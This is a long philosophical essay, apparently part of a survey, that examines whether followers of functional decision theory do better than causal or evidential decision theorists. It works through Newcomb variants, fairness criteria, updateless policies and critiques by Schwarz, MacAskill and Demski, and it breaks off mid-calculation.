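Yudkowsky and Soares's case for FDT, like any reason to switch to it, depends on the claim that agents who follow it earn more. Whether they do depends on which agents we compare them with, and opponents of FDT can choose a comparison in which FDT agents earn less.

### Two ways to count the same winnings

Suppose 1,000 followers of FDT and 1,000 followers of CDT face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group. Followers of EDT would do the same as followers of CDT.

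| | Both boxes are full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of FDT | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Followers of CDT | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The functional agents average $979,010 more than the causal agents. But a causal agent never gets less than a functional agent who saw the same thing. Among people who see two full boxes, the causal agents get $1,000 more, and among people who see an empty box B, everyone gets $1,000.

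Both counts are correct. They differ because functional agents see full boxes far more often. If 99% of the causal agents had also seen full boxes, they would have averaged 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $990 more than the functional agents. So the functional agents' whole advantage comes from what they see, and the choices they then make slightly reduce their average.

We can write this as a formula. Let π be a policy, *o* something the agent might observe, and U(*o*, *a*) her average payoff if she does *a* after observing *o*. The value of the policy is:

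V(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) × U(*o*, π(*o*))

Defenders of FDT compare values of V, while their opponents compare values of U for the observation the agent has actually made. If P(*o* | π) is the same for every policy, both comparisons favour the same acts, because the agent maximises V by maximising each term in the sum. They can disagree only if the chance of seeing something depends on what the agent would do on seeing it.

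Replying to a reader of his review, Schwarz rejects the population average as a test. He would rather judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and by that test selfish agents who follow causal decision theory generally do best. An agent who sees two full boxes can't choose to have seen something else, so Schwarz doesn't credit her theory with filling them. A functional decision theorist replies that his test leaves out most of the benefit an agent gets from her way of deciding.

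Another reader compared thought experiments to the unit tests programmers use to check their code. In this comparison, the decision theory is a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if no other strategy scores higher than the one it returns, and the reader claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz answered that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails all the tests in his post. The reader would score a complete strategy by its average payoff, while Schwarz would start from what the agent has seen and score only what she does next.

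### Opportunities and decisions

Lewis and Joyce answered the argument from riches by saying that two-boxers are poor because they had worse options. Wells develops this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He argues that the usual argument against CDT fails because of this difference.

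Schwarz illustrates the point with a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. He concludes that riches are relevant only if everyone faces the same choice.

Functional decision theorists can accept that principle and deny that it helps CDT. The host chooses each person's menu according to what they have endorsed, so nobody can get the good menu by ordering differently. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box for anyone she expects to leave the thousand dollars behind. In the transparent problem, everyone starts in the same position if the problem begins when the predictor examines them. If it begins when they see the boxes, most functional agents and most causal agents face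 different choices. So we have to decide when the problem begins before we can use the requirement of equal opportunity to determine which comparison is right.

An earlier draft of Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* discusses the same difficulty from the causal side. Erica, the one-boxer, says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if a person repeatedly faces the same choice and always chooses the same way. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities. When Erica asks which comparison would be fair, Chloe first appeals to familiar formulations of CDT. She finally settles on the creation of wealth, which is still a causal standard.

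Comparing average winnings doesn't always favour the same theory. In Arntzenius's (2008) baseball bet, followers of EDT lose money on average while followers of CDT gain. Wells constructs a new problem in which he thinks the argument from riches succeeds, this time against EDT. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another case, involving a series of choices, where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He adds that for almost any two theories, there is a case where one does better on average than the other.

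Some philosophers have responded by looking for a "success-first" decision theory, whose followers get rich in Newcomb's problem and also do well in other problems. They don't think getting rich in Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because its success doesn't carry over to other problems. FDT is an obvious candidate, since Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it for doing well in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. But if Weatherson is right, no theory will win in every problem, so supporters of a success-first theory have to say which problems count.

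Causal theorists can't always blame an agent's losses on bad options. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described an offer that a causal agent accepts even though she can expect to lose money. A seller has two closed boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the agent's choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box she predicted the agent would not buy. Whichever box the agent buys therefore contains $3 with probability 0.25, so she loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1).

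The causal agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that the agent would buy both boxes, so the agent's probabilities that the seller predicted the first box and that the seller predicted the second add up to at most 1. At least one of them is 0.5 or less, so the corresponding box has at least a 0.5 chance of containing $3. That makes it worth at least $1.50 to the agent, and she buys it for $1. An evidential agent keeps her money, and so does a functional agent if the seller's prediction comes from a model of how the agent decides.

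Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that one could turn CDT's mistakes into a money pump, but they did not show how. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "money pump dilemma" for CDT and attributes CDT's failure in it to a "causal delusion that the expected value of the game is positive".

The offer is harder for a causal theorist to explain away than Newcomb's problem. Anyone can refuse and lose nothing, so buyers can't say they had no better option. Three-quarters of them buy an empty box, and they would have been a dollar richer had they refused, even with the contents of both boxes the same. A causal theorist can still say that each buyer chose well by the probabilities she had while deliberating. But once she has settled on a box, she has good reason to think it is empty. The offer is strong evidence that following CDT sometimes leaves people worse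 off, though it supports EDT as much as FDT.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every possible situation and restrict their claim to fair problems. In their informal description, the agent's beliefs must also be accurate, and the outcome must depend only on how she behaves "in the dilemma at hand".

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay against the theory, gives several examples of worlds in which people do better by not believing in FDT. One is the actual world, where, the essay says, academic philosophers will think a believer silly. In another, the government tortures everyone who holds the view. In a third example, which resembles Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor offers the agent a box that contains $1,000,000 only if she would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

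One reader answered that anyone can invent such a world for any theory. For example, Omega, the usual perfect predictor, could kill everyone who follows the theory and make everyone else rich. This is enough to answer the torture example, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded the point.

The essayist expects the reply that these cases are unfair, and argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it also makes the money in a box depend on the agent's judgement about a decision problem. But the agent in Newcomb's problem can choose an act that goes with a full box, and no such act is available to the agent whom the essayist's predictor offers a box. Yudkowsky and Soares's description does separate the two cases, though it doesn't explain why a theory of rationality should be judged only on cases like Newcomb's problem.

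The essayist's better objection is that each theory does best by its own measure. If defenders of FDT count only the utility that comes from the agent's decision algorithm, causal theorists can say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and evidential theorists can say that EDT gets the most evidentially.

Schwarz had found the same problem in the phrase "depends on". If we mean evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidential theorists will say this is the right standard. Causal theorists will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on what is already in box B, which is outside the agent's control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a third reading on which functional agents do get more over the long run in many fair problems, though not in all. He calls it peculiar and "tailored to FDT", and says nobody has given an independent criterion by which FDT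 always does better.

In the smoking lesion problem, comparing acts gives a different result from comparing theories. Abstainers are healthier than smokers in a mixed population, but evidential agents are healthier than others only if the lesion also affects which theory people adopt. The June 2026 essay claims that evidential agents do best because fewer of them smoke and so they are healthier on average. But if one person in five has the lesion, whatever theory they follow, then the cancer rate is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.6% among both evidential and functional agents. The evidential agents are no healthier, and they miss the pleasure of smoking.

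Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise a further difficulty in a footnote. Somebody has a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose there are two buttons and the fine is $1,000. The functional agent pays whichever button she presses, because her copy presses it too. A causal agent who correctly guesses which button the copy pressed can press the other and pay nothing.

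This game seems to meet the informal definition, because the fine depends only on which button a person presses, not on why she presses it. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless regard the game as unfair to the functional agent. They think we should compare her with a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, and he would do no better. But they don't know whether a matching problem for another theory always exists, or how to find one in general.

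### Profiting from other people's functional decisions

A reader of Schwarz's review suggested a less artificial case of this kind, which Schwarz restates. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him pay. She explains that on Monday she had been reading about FDT and worked out that it recommends returning the money in his situation. This amused her so much that she gave him $20. If FDT had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him $10.

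A Fred who follows FDT compares having $11 with having $10, and he returns the $9. This leaves him $9 poorer than a Fred whose theory tells him to keep the money, who has $20. Alice needn't know which theory Fred follows, so the reader argued that her behaviour is fair by any normal definition. FDT's advice got both Freds an extra $10 on Monday, so that gain doesn't make up the difference between them.

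Something similar can happen in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between strangers. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the twin version, a fraction *f* of the population follows FDT, and the rest follow CDT. People meet in random pairs, and nobody can tell which theory the other person follows. The FDT agents all reason alike. If they cooperate, each expects *f* × $1,000,000, and if they defect, everyone gets $1,000, so they cooperate whenever *f* is above 0.1%.

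The causal agents defect. A causal agent gets $1,001,000 when she meets a functional agent and $1,000 when she meets another causal agent, so her average is *f* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more than the functional agents average, however many of them there are. At *f* = 50%, the functional agents average $500,000 and the causal agents $501,000. The functional agents are right that they would all be much poorer if FDT told them to defect, but they still have less than the causal agents who exploit them.

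The ranking reverses if people can recognise one another's theories. Functional agents then cooperate only among themselves and average *f* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *f*) × $1,000, while causal agents always get $1,000.

The result of simulated evolution therefore depends on whether the designer lets the agents recognise one another, so it is not a neutral way to compare the theories. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has functional agents compete directly against followers of other theories, and argues that FDT also performs well in more classical problems of game theory. In such a contest, however, a way of deciding spreads if its followers get higher payoffs than their neighbours. With the payoffs above, functional agents would take over a population whose members recognise one another, but among strangers they would decline to about one in a thousand,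 at which point they too would start to defect.

Schwarz argues that functional agents do badly in a case he calls Procreation. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that he would never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that functional agents in this situation have much worse lives than causal agents.

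Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life with children 30, and not existing 0. Let *p* be his probability that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 30. If it recommends against it, he gets 0 with probability *p* and 100 otherwise, for an expected value of (1 − *p*) × 100. Having children therefore has the higher expected value when *p* is above 0.7. An agent who follows causal decision theory treats his existence as certain and stays childless.

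Schwarz's readers made three objections:

- The first, in January 2019, was that the story leads to an infinite regress. If every ancestor followed FDT and faced this choice, each must have had a parent with the same reason, and the chain has to begin with somebody who had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's choice to be only probable, and that he could see no statistical sense in which functional agents do better here.
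- The second, in January 2022, was that the two agents face different payoffs. The causal agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, and the functional agent chooses between a bad life and none.
- The third, in October 2022, was that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the way the son's does. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe that he did. He said he was willing to be corrected, but would need to see FDT properly applied to the case.

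The second objection seems the most useful, though it needs a different explanation. In Schwarz's story the father follows FDT, whichever theory the son follows. A causal son exists only because his father followed FDT and accepted misery, but he declines to do the same, so he benefits from FDT as Alice's other Fred does. The substitution that Yudkowsky and Soares want in the copying game would have us compare a functional agent whose father followed FDT with a causal agent whose father followed CDT. But the causal father would have stayed childless, so there would be no causal son to compare.

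This defence works only if we count never having been born as an outcome that an agent can suffer. If we compare only people who exist and face the choice, causal agents live better, as Schwarz says. In Procreation, as in the transparent problem, which agent does better depends on whether we look only at people already in the situation or also count how they came to be in it.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares mean by utility achieved

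In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets more utility, and finds that they don't always mean the same thing. Sometimes they mean how much utility a theory's followers get, and sometimes how much an agent would average if she faced one problem repeatedly. They also speak of utility "in expectation", without specifying when to take the expectation, and of what theories tend to achieve in practice. Elsewhere they limit the claim to fair problems, or refer to how much the agent would get in possible worlds other than her own.

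In the transparent problem, a functional agent expects more money than a causal agent does before they look at the boxes. After both have seen that the boxes are full, the functional agent expects $1,000 less than the causal agent.

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares most often judge how well a theory does by the utility it would produce over the lifetime of an agent who ran it. Schwarz describes the same test as an engineer's problem of building an agent that scores as highly as possible over its life. Both point out that the answer depends on the world the agent will live in. The dilemma between strangers illustrates this, and nobody in it punishes a belief. MacAskill adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment. A person would do best by running a set of rough rules, so none of the three theories would win by this test.

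MacAskill also reconsiders Yudkowsky and Soares's question about which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. He would hope that she followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew that she didn't have it. If a long-dead predictor had filled some boxes, he would hope for EDT or FDT when he didn't know their contents, but for CDT when he knew them and she didn't.

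His answers change with what he knows because what he hopes for depends on what would be good news. If a daughter might have the gene, it would be good news that she followed a theory whose followers tend to be healthy, even if following it did nothing for her health. Yudkowsky and Soares's original argument has the same weakness because it also relies on what would be good news, a measure they reject when an agent is choosing for herself. They would do better to ask which theory a parent should teach her. A causal theorist can often agree to teach her FDT, because teaching it early enough affects later predictions.

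### Judging policies by the prior

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares should have said more exactly what they meant, and he proposes that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem. UDT meets this standard by definition. Demski takes the claim that FDT does better to mean that FDT recommends the same acts as UDT, and he mostly doesn't endorse the claim where the two theories differ.

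His standard applies most clearly to single-player games in extensive form, which game theorists draw as trees. At some branching points the outcome is random, and at others the agent chooses. Points that the agent can't tell apart form a single information state, and a policy assigns one act to each information state. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff. To include a predictor, we can add a point at which the predictor's model of the agent chooses, and put it in the same information state as the agent's real choice.

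The transparent problem has two information states, "both boxes full" and "box B empty", and therefore four policies:

| On seeing both boxes full | On seeing box B empty | Expected payoff by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take only box B | $10,010 |

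Followers of FDT use the first policy. Followers of CDT and EDT use the third, because at each point they make the choice that would be best if the tree began there. Game theorists call the requirement to choose this way subgame optimality. Demski describes UDT as what remains when we drop it.

He claims that this setting needs no definition of fairness because it is too simple to represent an unfair problem. A tree contains only chance events, choices, information and payoffs, so it can't include a rule that the agent burns at the stake if she reached her choices by following FDT. It can include a predictor who rewards people for what they would do in some other problem, but then it must include that problem too, and the best policy takes the reward into account.

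MacAskill knew of the proposal when he published his critique, and objected that it would make an agent ignore what she learns. Suppose his prior was that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He says the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility according to the prior, but he should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers the objection completely by replying that the prior ranks policies, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "take avocado". If the prior gives a 70% chance that MacAskill prefers avocado, and the preferred sandwich is worth 10 and the other nothing, always taking avocado has an expected value of 7, while taking the preferred one has a value of 10. What MacAskill would do if he found he preferred hummus doesn't affect his chance of finding that out, so the best policy by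 the prior is to follow the evidence. In the transparent problem, the agent's policy does affect what she is likely to see, so the best policy by the prior can differ from following the evidence.

The standard also gives a sensible result in Arntzenius's bet. The predictor is guaranteed to be able to tell the agent truthfully whether she will win only if she bets on the same team whatever he says. Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents on average and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents, so a follower of UDT bets on the Yankees. If an agent bet on the Yankees after hearing "you will win" and on the Red Sox after hearing "you will lose", either announcement would be false whenever the Red Sox won.

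But Demski's standard no longer supports the claim that functional agents get more than other people. In the copying game, the functional agent's tree contains a single information state for herself and her copy. Every policy available to her leads to the fine, so hers is as good as any. In the causal agent's tree, the copy's button is a chance event, and he may be able to avoid the fine. The two agents are playing different games, and Demski's standard requires only that each choose the best policy in their own. The two Freds also play different games, as do the strangers in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes the claim for FDT easier to defend but weaker, since a functional agent may have the best policy available to her and still end up poorer than a causal agent.

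The standard also assumes that somebody has specified where the decision tree begins. If it begins after the agent has seen two full boxes, the best policy is to take both. Demski's rule is that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should judge agents by how they do in the whole construction. A problem that mentions a predictor and her error rate therefore has to include the cases in which the agent sees something other than two full boxes.

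Under this rule, the prior matters even after the agent has learned what happened. Demski recognises that FDT gives the prior primary importance, whereas CDT and EDT give it no importance once the agent has made her observation. A causal or evidential theorist can therefore accept every figure in the table of policies and deny that the agent should now follow the policy with the highest one. MacAskill doesn't find the standard compelling, and he thinks it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention it.

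Another commenter on the critique pointed out that UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking any person in them as "me". Suppose a predictor runs a conscious simulation of the agent, and the simulated person cares only about what happens to herself. She gains nothing by helping to fill a box for someone else, and UDT as it stands can't represent her preferences.

Demski also says that his standard doesn't yet cover games with several players, or agents who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. Even with one player, whoever draws the tree must decide which other processes share an information state with the agent, and the standard doesn't settle that choice. If the predictor's model of the agent shares one, one-boxing is the best policy in the transparent problem. If we instead treat her prediction as a chance event that merely tends to match the agent's choice,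 taking both boxes is best.

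## Is the theory definite enough to adopt or compare?

We can calculate what functional agents earn only if we know which choice FDT recommends, and for that we need a graph of what depends on the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph for the standard problems. Critics object that nobody has explained how to draw it in general, and that in some cases there may be no right way.

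### Supposing that a function had a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to define FDT with an operator that takes any mathematical statement, true or false, and returns the probabilities everything else would have if the statement were true. They admit that it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so their formula needs a graph supplied in advance. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

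In one variant of the theory, the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, since she could really have used a different one. The variant fails because the predictor studied the function she actually uses. For the prediction to change with her choice, she must suppose that her actual function behaves like the other one, which is the impossible supposition the variant was meant to avoid.

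In his referee report, Schwarz says that we have no good models for supposing impossible things. The familiar cases are proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes, for example, that there is a largest prime number and derives consequences until she reaches a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

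Schwarz's next worry is that the theory makes an agent's probabilities incoherent. An agent might suppose that her function returns "one box" when it in fact returns "both boxes". She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could hardly calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic entails that the function returns "both boxes", and the probability axioms require her to be certain of whatever her certainties entail. She must either break that requirement or give probability 1 to two incompatible outputs.

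This also threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's use of a theorem from Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic conditions on preference and belief. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something, and that supposing an act makes the act certain. According to Schwarz, FDT seems to violate the second assumption in blackmail cases. If FDT recommended refusing, the threat would probably never arrive, so the agent would have nothing to refuse. FDT's defenders could still calculate expected utilities without the theorem, but they would need another justification for maximising them.

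The graph also has to show what stays fixed when an output changes. Schwarz asks whether an agent may, when FDT returns one act in one problem and a different act in another, hold the second output fixed while imagining a change to the first. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in a different problem.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine an ordinary room with a different amount of money in a box. They reply that she only has to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor's prediction would differ if her function had a different output, rather than evaluate impossible suppositions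 in general. People already answer such narrow questions fairly well. This suggests the problem may be solvable, but it doesn't show how to solve it.

Demski has a better answer to the worry about probability: logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything one's knowledge entails. An agent who uses it can be unsure what her own function returns, much as a mathematician can be unsure about an unproved conjecture. Demski concedes that this doesn't supply the suppositions FDT needs. So far it has yielded only probabilities conditional on a logical statement, which are closer to EDT and match FDT only in some problems. An agent might learn that her function returns "smoke" and take this as evidence that she has the lesion, although the lesion doesn't depend on her function.

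Demski says the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. He argued that CDT could not, because physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event also means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter answered that we can describe physics as a system whose state changes over time, and suppose that the state suddenly became different. This violates physical law but is well defined. Demski later withdrew his argument, saying that it needed more than "physics is math". He had also argued that EDT fails for an agent who can prove what she will do, because she then can't condition on doing anything else. That argument still stands, but it isn't a problem for CDT.

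### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

Even with a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, an agent would still have to know which processes in the world compute her function. MacAskill argues that this depends on interpretation. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not, so for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If "−" marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, the calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If it marks positive numbers there, the calculator computes the same sum as ours and only the notation differs. MacAskill holds that, beyond the physical processes, there is no fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. A predictor's simulation would likewise count as running the agent's algorithm under one interpretation of its symbols but not under another,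 so FDT would recommend one box or both depending on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

Several readers replied that the agent doesn't need the two algorithms to be the same. It is enough that they are isomorphic, meaning that we can turn one into the other by relabelling inputs and outputs. If a simulation prints "deux boîtes" whenever the agent would say "both boxes", she can allow for the translation. A July 2026 post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, makes this exact. Let *f* be one process's function, *g* the other's, and φ a reversible relabelling. The two are isomorphic if, for every input *x* in the relevant range:

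φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*))

For the calculators, φ keeps the inputs the same and reverses the sign of each output. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can therefore predict −7336 on the other, regardless of what the minus sign means to that calculator's owners.

This answers the calculator example, but MacAskill gives a harder one. Most accounts of computation allow many mappings from physical states to computational ones, so a single process may count as running many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her decision about the boxes. Allowing any relabelling makes such accidental matches easier to find. If the algorithm has only one input and two possible outputs, we could match the agent's choice to the state of any light switch.

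Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude cases like the economy. He thinks he already needs a fact about which computations a physical process runs, because whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on it. Someone who doesn't hold a computational view of the mind doesn't have this reason to expect such a fact.

The 2026 post avoids the general question by counting only those isomorphisms that an agent can identify, test and use to her advantage. She might find an exact copy of herself, the same code on another machine, or a differently written program that gives the same answers over the range that matters. If she can't look inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and try to make its outputs differ from her own. A light switch that matched her only by chance would soon fail this test. She can also run random trials on a supposed predictor to see whether it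 tracks her decisions or only something correlated with them.

### A predictor who only asks where the agent is from

A predictor doesn't have to model the agent's reasoning. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another might rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. Because a predictor only has to be a little better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, MacAskill thinks the vast majority would predict the choice without modelling the agent's reasoning. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem, even though its support for one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept it. In his view, the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her predictions.

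Many of FDT's defenders accept two-boxing when the predictor goes by nationality alone. An English agent will then find box B empty and a Scottish agent will find it full, whatever they decide, so each would lose $1,000 by leaving box A behind. A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* at MIRI says that the agent should ask whether the predictor uses features that her decision controls. Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the act is evidence about the money, from functional ones, in which the money depends on the agent's function. The transparent problem is only functional, and the nationality problem can be only evidential.

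The example doesn't always separate FDT from EDT either. Another commenter notes that if the predictor never fills the box for the English, an English agent who knows this can't get the million even by one-boxing. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes too. The theories disagree only if her choice would give her new evidence about the prediction, perhaps because she doesn't know which of her features the predictor uses.

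Accepting two-boxing is reasonable if the prediction depends only on nationality. But the tendency of Scots to one-box has some explanation, which may involve how they reason. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that the tale is connected with why a Scottish agent two-boxes. If her decision function returned "one box", those 10% might one-box too.

Suppose the predictor fills the box for everyone from a country where most people one-box, and that if a Scottish agent one-boxes, the share of Scots who do so rises by 10 percentage points. If 80% of Scots already one-box, the box is full whatever she does, so she should take both boxes. But if only 45% do, the rise to 55% fills the box, so she should take one. To apply FDT, she needs to know how many other people's decisions would change with hers. Demski himself thinks FDT may recommend two-boxing more often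 than we would like. He treats this as a requirement for a future theory of logical suppositions to meet.

### Small changes that flip the recommendation

MacAskill also objects that FDT requires a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, when no such line exists. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking problem, both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in box B. He expects FDT to recommend taking both boxes. Now suppose the condition affects the money only because somebody examines it and fills the box for people it will cause to one-box. He expects FDT to recommend one-boxing here, because a predictor is now involved. We can then make the predictor less and less sophisticated until she is hardly an agent at all. At some point the recommendation must switch back to taking both boxes, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change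 could have this effect.

Defenders answer that every theory that picks the best option has such switches. A traveller who always books the cheaper of two similar hotels may switch hotels when one raises its price by a cent. Demski adds that CDT also switches as the probability that an act causes a good outcome gradually changes.

Whether this answer works depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which returning "one box" rather than "both boxes" raises the probability that box B is full. One-boxing gains *d* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so FDT switches to one-boxing when *d* passes 0.1 percentage points. At 0.09 points two-boxing is better by $100, and at 0.11 points one-boxing is better by $100, so the choice matters little near the switch, as with the hotels. But if dependence were all or nothing, *d* might jump from zero to 98 points, and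 the advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that dependence comes in degrees, because they hold that an imperfect model weakens it without eliminating it, but they don't say how to measure *d*.

MacAskill may also be wrong about what FDT recommends once somebody examines the condition. The commenter from MIRI would still draw the condition upstream of the agent's decision, in which case FDT recommends that she take both boxes whether or not anyone examines it. This fits Soares and Levinstein's treatment of the predictor who bases predictions on eye colour. It is still hard to say when examining a condition in someone's brain amounts to modelling how she decides.

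The 2026 post accepts that there are even more switches between one-boxing and two-boxing than MacAskill thought. Its agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases the prediction on her nationality, and usually does so if the predictor is a shrewd person relying on gut feeling. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box in the simulation and both in reality.

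### Attempts at a precise version

People sympathetic to FDT have tried for years to make its suppositions exact. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs. Demski regards modal UDT as perhaps the most interesting simple model. It defines possibility using provability logic. The agent is deterministic, so only one act will occur, but what the agent can and can't prove gives it a well-defined set of possibilities to compare. Demski notes that modal UDT doesn't use FDT's graphs, so it is a version of FDT only in a loose sense. He also says that such simple models fail in Agent Simulates Predictor problems, in which the agent can work out what the predictor has predicted.

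MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that FDT combines. Their graphs contain a node for the agent's act and another for her decision rule, or policy. A predictor responds to the rule. If *R* is the rule and *U* is utility, FDT picks the rule *r* with the highest value of:

EU(*r*) = E[*U* | do(*R* = *r*)]

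The symbol E stands for the expected value. Unlike CDT's calculation, this one is "updateless": it doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. It also uses a graph of logical dependence, in which changing her rule changes the rule of anyone who runs the same code. Either feature can occur without the other, and EDT can be updateless too, so there are six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent problem, both boxes full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
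|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The table shows that little of FDT's success depends on impossible suppositions. Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. It is close to Schwarz's suggestion that the agent should suppose only that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice, which could have been true. Updateless CDT differs from FDT against the twin, because changing one person's rule doesn't physically change the other's. It would also two-box against Meacham's predictor, because she finished her work before the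 agent was born.

Updateless EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities and matches FDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. Someone who wants FDT's practical results could therefore get nearly all of them without accepting its theory of dependence.

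Updateless EDT, updateless CDT and FDT also differ in how an agent could learn what she needs to know. For updateless EDT, she can observe similar agents and record their rules and results. For updateless CDT, she can in principle run an experiment that randomly assigns rules to agents, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, "even in principle", how an agent would discover the logical dependencies that FDT needs.

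A commenter on MacAskill's critique suggested that Brian Hedden had developed a version of FDT, since Hedden bases choice on what would happen if the agent acted differently rather than on what her act causes. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden argues that the two differ in a deterministic world, because if the agent had acted otherwise, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, though she can't cause either to be different. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), Gallow replies that Hedden's theory is the most popular version of CDT, not a rival to it. Whether or not Gallow is right, Hedden's suppositions are about acts, which the agent might really have performed, so they don't show how an agent following FDT should suppose that a function had a different output.

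The agent in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* first calculates what CDT recommends and the expected utility of doing it. She then looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too, and weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism is real. If the best of these policies beats CDT's recommendation, she adopts it. Otherwise she follows CDT.

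The rule has a flaw if taken literally. In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the agent's probability that the predictor's process matches hers. Let *b* be her probability that box B is full if the process doesn't match, which is also the probability CDT uses.

- One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *b* × $1,000,000.
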